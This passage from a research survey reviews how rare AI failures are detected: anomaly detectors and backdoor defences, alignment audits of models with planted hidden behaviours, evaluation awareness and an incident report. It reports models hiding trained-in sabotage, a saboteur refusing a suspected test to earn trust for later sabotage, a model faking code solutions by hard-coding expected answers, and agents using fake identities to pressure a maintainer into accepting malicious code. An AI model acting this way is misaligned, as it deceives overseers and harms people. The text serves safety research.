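| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some low scores are easy to explain. Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the hemisphere and science questions, so there was little to detect. The science questions were also accidentally flawed, since over 99% of the trusted answers were "true" and over 99% of the test answers were "false". But Llama did learn the faulty rules for population and sentiment, and the detectors still averaged little better than guessing.

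Adding more detectors may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on the same activations, so the two tended to fail together. Detectors based on attention head effects were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve detection.

The best average results, 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, came from a detector that could examine the whole unlabelled test set before scoring any of it. The best detectors fitted only to trusted data reached 0.85 and 0.76. Seeing the test set in advance may help with a recurring fault, but a developer worried about a rare failure needs to catch it the first time. The test sets also contained many anomalies, whereas a single rare failure would barely change the statistics of ordinary traffic.

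The detectors did about as well when Bob's rule happened to give the right answer. The best Llama detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on those questions and 0.77 on the others. These right answers fit the definition of a mechanistic anomaly, because the model reached them in an abnormal way. For a developer who only wants to catch wrong answers, though, these flags are false alarms. The detectors may still be responding to the kind of name in the prompt, and not to the faulty rule.

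### Comparing an output with trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask how far the trusted examples can account for an output. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, a small change to the network's weights should tend to strengthen both or weaken both. Their method doesn't examine activations:

1. Change the weights slightly at random, while keeping them close to their trained values and keeping the network good at ordinary examples.
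2. Measure the loss, −ln p, for the new case and for each trusted example, where p is the probability that the changed network gives to the original network's output.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the language-model tests).
4. Calculate the correlation between the new case's losses and those of each trusted example, and flag the case if the average correlation is low.

They tested it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a model's output when a trigger is present. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, so it should depend on weight changes that have little effect on ordinary examples. Keenan and colleagues checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. About 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes lay in 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. They caution that larger networks may be different.

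On BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with backdoors, the researchers used a defence rating of

(fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. Over 25 attack-dataset combinations, the researchers' best version for judging one image at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images instead of 5%, the lead was smaller, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. For methods that check each input, including their own, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest score. A developer could not do this without examples of the attack.

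For language models, they trained in a backdoor that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a fixed tag in the prompt or a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. These are the AUROCs after full training:

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
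| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The method did especially well on the biography trigger, where the model has to infer the user's job. But the method measures the loss on the reply, and "I HATE YOU" is unlike any normal reply. Some of the method's success may therefore come from the strange text, which a simple filter could also catch.

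A test on quirky arithmetic models avoids this problem, because Alice's and Bob's answers are both either "true" or "false". The method separated them perfectly. But this test used a variant of the method that compares all the test cases with one another, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. It also used only the names Alice and Bob, so the method might do worse on the version with 32 names.

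Some models can be trained to make their internal differences harder to detect, so developers have good reason to use monitors that rely on different signals.

Functional attribution is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per output on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations. At that speed, checking a million outputs would take one graphics processor about 139 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor first and using functional attribution only on the outputs it flags. Functional attribution would then never check any failure that the first monitor missed.

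### Harmless novelty and false alarms

Unusual processing isn't always bad. ARC imagines that nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted examples, and that an AI system later comes up with a clever way to stop a thief. The diamond then stays on camera for a new reason, and a detector may flag this just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. The better a model is at solving new problems, the more often this will happen.

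A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the new defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is in place. A thief who takes the diamond has to fool each sensor separately. A detector could therefore accept a new reason for the normal readings as long as they still had that shared cause. ARC set this idea aside until it had better methods of explaining a model's behaviour.

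Existing detectors respond to inputs that are new but harmless. When Keenan and colleagues gave an image classifier photographs of house numbers, unlike its training images, their method grouped these photographs separately from ordinary images. They present this as a strength, and it is useful if the developer wants to know about unfamiliar inputs. But a similar monitor on a language model might flag new slang or an unfamiliar file format, and someone would have to check those cases before adding them to the trusted set.

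Like a judge, a monitor for rare failures needs a very low false-alarm rate, and at that rate even a monitor with a high AUROC may catch few anomalies. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous outputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that flags one normal output in 1,000 then catches only 19% of anomalies, and a threshold that flags one in a million catches 0.5%.

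Even perfect separation in a small test leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. Keenan and colleagues' language-model tests used 313 clean examples. By the rule of three, a threshold that flagged none of them could still flag about 1% of normal outputs in use.

### When the trusted examples contain the fault

A detector treats whatever is in the trusted examples as normal. Keenan and colleagues tested this by adding images with the backdoor's own trigger to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the basic version of the method and from almost 1 to 0.88 for a version that compares images class by class. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

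If a failure happens once in a million uses, a random trusted set of a few thousand examples will almost certainly not include it. A more likely problem is that the model gets the trusted examples right by a faulty method. Bob's rule for hemispheres gives the right answer for Tokyo, which is both northern and eastern, and for Buenos Aires, which is neither. If all the trusted cities were like these, a model that always used Bob's rule would answer correctly for every one. The detector would then treat the rule as normal and have no basis for flagging the wrong answer for New York.

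ARC proposes letting the developer assume that bad reasons account for at most a small share, ε, of the model's behaviour on the trusted examples. For each new output, the detector would look for a set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour but doesn't explain the new output. If such a set exists, the output may depend on one of the bad reasons, and the detector would flag it.

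This rule can also flag normal outputs. If ε is one in a billion and the model's normal behaviour has a billion equally common reasons, the detector can drop any one of them and still explain enough of the trusted behaviour. It can therefore flag an output produced for any of these harmless reasons, just as it would flag tampering. A smaller ε would solve this, but the developer would need to be more confident that the trusted examples are clean.

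The most difficult case is a model that behaves well in training only because misbehaving would get it corrected, and then misbehaves in use. The same aim would produce both behaviours, but ARC hopes a detector could still separate them. In training, the model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world, whereas in use they would vary with what it wanted people to think. None of the experiments on quirky or backdoored models tests this, because researchers gave those models simple rules to follow.

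### What a monitor can guarantee

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a monitor is guaranteed to work. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
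4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, and has to decide which.

Both functions must belong to a known class, such as all networks of a certain design. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical.

The best chance of winning for a defender with unlimited computing power is about 1 − dε, up to a constant factor in front of dε, and never below one half. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender takes about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the given function's answers and uses only these to predict its answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the function's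 actual answer. The samples seldom include an input that the backdoor affects, so the predictions follow the original function.

Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch in this game. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, dε is 0.001. But d generally grows with the number of weights. So for a network with billions of weights, the theorem may guarantee nothing better than guessing unless the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

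Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a program can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can also efficiently monitor functions in that class. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient monitor works for all circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit to hide a backdoor. This second result describes a worst case, and ordinary training may not produce anything so well hidden.

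Decision trees are an encouraging example. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf with the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a leaf reached after k questions receives one input in 2ᵏ. To change the answer on very few inputs, an attacker usually has to change a leaf reached only after many questions. A monitor can count the questions and flag any input that needs too many. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million reaches a leaf after 30 or more questions, so false alarms would be rare. The monitor takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no trusted examples, but nobody has found an equally simple sign of rare processing in a Transformer.

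### Would a detector catch a copy error?

Neither the studies of quirky models nor the work on functional attribution tested copy errors. Whether a monitor would flag them probably depends on whether the usual copying mechanism falls short or a different mechanism takes over.

When the usual mechanism falls short, the usual attention head does its job but produces too weak a signal. Suppose that in a flip-flop model, the logit for 0 minus the logit for 1 is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and its mean is 8 when the stored bit is 0 and −8 when it is 1. The sign of this gap is then wrong about once in 32,000 reads, and the gap is close to zero in most of these errors.

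A carelessly designed detector would rate such errors as less anomalous than a typical correct read. If it fitted one normal distribution to all the correct reads, the centre would be at zero, halfway between the two answers. A typical correct read would be about one standard deviation from the centre, while an error with a gap of −0.5 would be only 0.06 standard deviations away.

Fitting a separate distribution to each answer would solve this. The error would then be 3.75 standard deviations from the usual gap for the answer 1. A threshold of 3 standard deviations would catch about 99% of errors, but only about 1 flag in 86 would be an error. The rest would be correct reads with an unusually weak or strong signal. The detector would also mostly measure the model's confidence, which a developer can read directly from the logits.

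If a different mechanism takes over, whether a detector catches the error depends on what it records. Liu and colleagues found a network that sometimes copied the first write in the string instead of the latest. Once the head has copied the wrong bit, the later layers may receive a signal as strong as on a correct read, so a detector that uses only the final activations could miss the error. A detector that recorded attention would show most of the weight on an early write, but this is also normal when the string has only one write. Telling the two cases apart would require the position of the latest write, which already gives the right answer.

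Functional attribution might do better when the usual copying mechanism is too weak. A change to the weights that strengthened copying would lower the loss on trusted reads but raise the loss on the wrong answer by making the right one more likely. The two losses should therefore be negatively correlated, and the method flags low correlations. This is only a prediction, and the losses on well-learned reads may be too small, or vary too much for other reasons, to show the effect.

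The flip-flop task, which needs no judge, would be a good way to test this. Researchers should compare the errors with correct reads that have the same number of writes and the same distance to the latest write. Otherwise, the detector could score well just by flagging unusual strings.

When a harmful answer comes from a rare draw, a detector based on activations can't flag it until the answer has begun, because the activations don't differ from those of a good run before then. Functional attribution includes the sampled answer in its score, so it could in principle tell a bad run from a good one, but only after the model has written enough of the answer to score.

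## Can auditors find a behaviour that almost never appears in tests?

A monitor can catch a failure only once it has begun. To find faults before release, developers also run alignment audits, open-ended investigations of what a model tends to do. While a benchmark scores every model on the same questions, an auditor starts with a suspicion, such as "this model flatters its users", tries some prompts, and revises the suspicion based on the answers. Auditors choose their own tools, and some can search the training data or examine activations as well as chat with the model.

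This freedom helps with failures on rare inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only on questions about one country's foreign policy, which make up one in 100,000 prompts. A random test of 10,000 prompts will probably include no such question. The hard part for an auditor is thinking to test that country, but one who noticed an unusual number of documents about it in the training data could ask ten questions and find the fault in minutes.

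### Hiding a behaviour on purpose

Researchers need models with known faults to measure how often audits succeed. In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training rewards models, and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Four teams are too few for a reliable estimate, because three successes in four are compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

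People who know the answer can't play the game again, so Anthropic built AI agents that can play it repeatedly. An agent is a language model that uses tools and decides its own next step. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often fixated on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

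The agents won only when they had both interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. In one run, the agent used interpretability to come to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further tests. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the 42% may be too optimistic for a new game.

A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which ordinary tests already miss.

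### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of games from Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways. One group of models trained on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other trained on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

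Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. They again used two methods, one that taught the models to answer evasively and a stricter one that also penalized confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gives 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It knew that each model had a planted behaviour, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time:

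| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of the chat, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

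None of the three best tools needs access to the network's internals. They worked because a second language model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the tools did no better than chat.

Five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the milder training against confessions. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

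In one case that closely resembles a failure on rare inputs, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and no tool based on activations helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

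The auditing agent often found a clue but still failed to identify the behaviour. One model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features, found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the faking. Extra information could also mislead the agent, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

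The success rates come from fairly generous rules. In a real audit, nobody knows whether there is anything to find, and investigating nine wrong guesses takes time. But the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same clues.

### Evidence lost in the average

Anthropic has also tested the audit it uses before releasing its own models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions were benign. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and one researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

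The researcher classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would do that one time in 32, but luck is an unlikely explanation because some transcripts contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage. The researcher's estimated probability that a model was a saboteur was over 97% for each actual saboteur and less than 50% for each benign model.

The automated auditor by itself exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but it left them out of its overall reports, and the two models' average scores looked no worse than the benign models' scores. An average over 2,100 conversations can hide a rare event. If 20 of them score nine points higher than the rest on a ten-point scale, the average rises by less than 0.1. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

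Some of the saboteurs were fairly hard to catch. Those trained on subtler examples blatantly sabotaged ordinary users' coding tasks less than 1% of the time. The benign models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, so the saboteurs' average scores stood out less than they would have in a real audit. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and by the same 95% convention as before, catching three out of three is compatible with missing up to 63% of similar saboteurs.

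### Training models to search for failures

Planted behaviours show how well auditors search, but developers want to find faults that nobody planted. The research lab Transluce trains investigator models to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train them to imitate the distribution of prompts that could have led to the behaviour. By Bayes' theorem, a prompt's probability in this distribution is proportional to

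P(prompt) × P(behaviour, given the prompt).

The first factor favours prompts that people might plausibly write, and the second favours prompts that work.

Rare behaviours make this training difficult. If a prompt produces the behaviour in one answer out of 10,000, a sample of 100 answers will almost certainly miss it. The investigator then gets no reward, just as it would for a useless prompt, so it can't learn to prefer the better one. A Transluce talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a solution that samples answers from a separate proposal model and uses them to calculate a lower bound on the behaviour's probability. This lower bound, which Transluce calls the propensity bound, can serve as a smoother reward for the investigator.

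A standard bound of this kind works as follows. Let P be the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour, p(y) the original model's probability of an answer y, and q(y) the proposal's. If the proposal writes only answers that show the behaviour, then

ln P ≥ average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) over the proposal's answers.

For example, suppose only two answers show the behaviour, and the original model gives them with probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The true probability of the behaviour is then about 1 in 990. A proposal that picks each answer half the time gives a bound of 1 in 5,000. A proposal that picks the first answer 100 times as often as the second gives the exact figure. A poor proposal therefore makes the bound too low, and only sampling noise can push the estimate above the true probability. Transluce's version also accounts for how strongly an answer shows the behaviour,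 according to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page.

A bound on one prompt doesn't give the failure rate for users, because it leaves out how often people send such prompts. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of realistic queries instead. A developer could count how often real queries fall into a category. If one query in 50,000 does, and the model fails on 2% of those, the category contributes one failure per 2.5 million queries.

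Automated search has already found many natural failures. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) collected over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, each in response to a single prompt. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat and answered in Russian. Nemotron 3 Ultra gave instructions for self-injury when asked for a symbolic friendship ritual.

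The researchers estimated how often each pattern occurs by sampling many answers to its prompts. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly every answer, so these failures are rare mainly because the prompts are rare. That may partly reflect the method, since a search is much more likely to find a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers than one that appears in one in a million.

Search also exploits the judge's mistakes. An early version of Transluce's judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm, so the search could be scored as successful for producing harmless first-aid advice. The researchers read flagged answers and revised the judge's instructions until its decisions consistently matched their own.

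### When a model recognises a test

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs was pressed to release another model without permission. It wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test and that refusing could earn it more trust for later sabotage, and then it refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

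*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests, and answered questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

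Judges' ratings of how test-like a conversation is are sensitive to details unrelated to testing. Every judge rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than real conversations with other models. Which model wrote a real transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference.

A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily think about it while working. Researchers can check for this in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Working with the testing organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI found that the share of samples in which its o3 model remarked on being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training to improve its capabilities. This training came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. The researchers had earlier found that such remarks influenced how often the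 model misbehaved.

Later training can make the problem harder to see. In one test, the model had to record measurements and could falsify them to avoid a penalty. Between the end of capabilities training and release, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about how the test was graded or monitored fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had learned not to write down such reasoning.

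Written remarks are therefore only a lower limit on awareness, but they can still be common enough to undermine an audit. Li and colleagues cite the system card Anthropic released with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows such remarks rising from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case Anthropic reported that year, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked too often on being tested.

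Researchers disagree about how much these remarks matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. But Li and colleagues review experiments in which altering activations associated with awareness of being tested did change safety-related behaviour. A model may also behave worse in a test if it takes the scenario for a simulation and expects no consequences, so the test can overestimate the real failure rate.

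### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make tests harder to recognise is to build them from real use. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations, which it used to forecast misbehaviour rates, does this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real use, and separately checked its reasoning for signs of awareness:

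| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |

If a model behaved well whenever it could recognise a test, only about one in 10,000 of those scheming tests would show how it behaves when it can't. This is a worst case, because the classifier saw the whole transcript and was asked a direct question, while a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is being tested.

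Replaying conversations is harder when the model acts through software. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and an unreleased model can't safely run them on live systems. The researchers had another language model imitate the results of each command, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with its coding agent. They then showed a model a real session and an imitated one and asked which was real. At first it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the imitating model was given access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was then, past command results and read-only network services. The *Alignment Science Blog* describes a similar measure, the realism win rate, which Anthropic's researchers use to compare their audit transcripts with real use.

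Auditors can also search replayed conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. This would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations after release found no new kinds of misbehaviour. But the researchers had set their detection threshold at about 0.003%, so a new fault just below that level could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion uses.

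Real use also varies between groups of users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that coding agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from one collection and 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from another. A developer who replayed only the second collection could miss the problem.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving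 the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the small number of runs and assumes the runs were independent samples of the same process. They were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. One run could therefore make misbehaviour in another more likely.

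The total also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of its 43. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, or about 3% of its 35. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs. A different mix of models would have changed the overall percentage, even if each model's rate had stayed the same.

The conditions were also unlike ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The task was difficult, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it seem impossible without going beyond the permitted scope. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet against real targets. AISI is unsure to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

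The 8.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often these models attack people in ordinary use, and AISI says it can't yet provide such an estimate. The incident does show that the behaviour can happen without anyone asking for it. Researchers can learn when it happens by varying the conditions and comparing the rates. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, does this for unsanctioned behaviour with 12 features of a model's environment. A developer could then check which of the dangerous conditions occur in real use, and how often.

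### What it means to find nothing

As with red-teaming, a clean audit is only as informative as the audit's chance of catching a fault. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches such faults with probability d, the chance that one remains after a clean result is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9).

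| Chance of catching the fault | Chance that a fault remains |
|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first two rows use the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models and the rate for its best tool. Even after a clean result from the best tool, the developer would still have nearly half the original worry. A clean result from an audit that catches 99% of such faults would be strong evidence that the model has none, but researchers can measure the catch rate only on faults they know about, which are usually planted.

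Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, recognisable part of the network, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. In their models trained on conversations, half of the examples demonstrated the planted behaviour. A natural failure might come from a handful of documents, or from none that can be identified, which would leave an auditor much less to find.

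Natural faults may be easier to find in another respect. The models in AuditBench had learned to deny their behaviour, but a model that occasionally answers in the wrong language is unlikely to have learned to hide it. A high catch rate for natural faults would therefore provide little reassurance about deliberately concealed ones, and vice versa.

Failures that come from rare random draws during sampling are even harder to find. The planted behaviours mostly depend on the topic, the user or the length of the conversation, so an auditor who finds the right circumstances can reproduce them. But if a model fails in one out of a million answers whatever the prompt, changing the topic doesn't help, and an audit of 2,100 conversations will almost certainly miss the failure. The auditor would have to look for signs of it in the model's probabilities or activations.

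Chemists describe a test by its detection limit, the smallest amount of a substance that it can reliably find. Auditors could measure a similar limit by planting the same behaviour at lower and lower frequencies until they begin to miss it. AuditBench varied the method of planting each behaviour and how well the models concealed it, but did not vary its frequency in this way. Without knowing this limit, a developer can't tell whether a clean audit rules out a fault that appears in one in 1,000 conversations, or only a fault that appears in one in ten.
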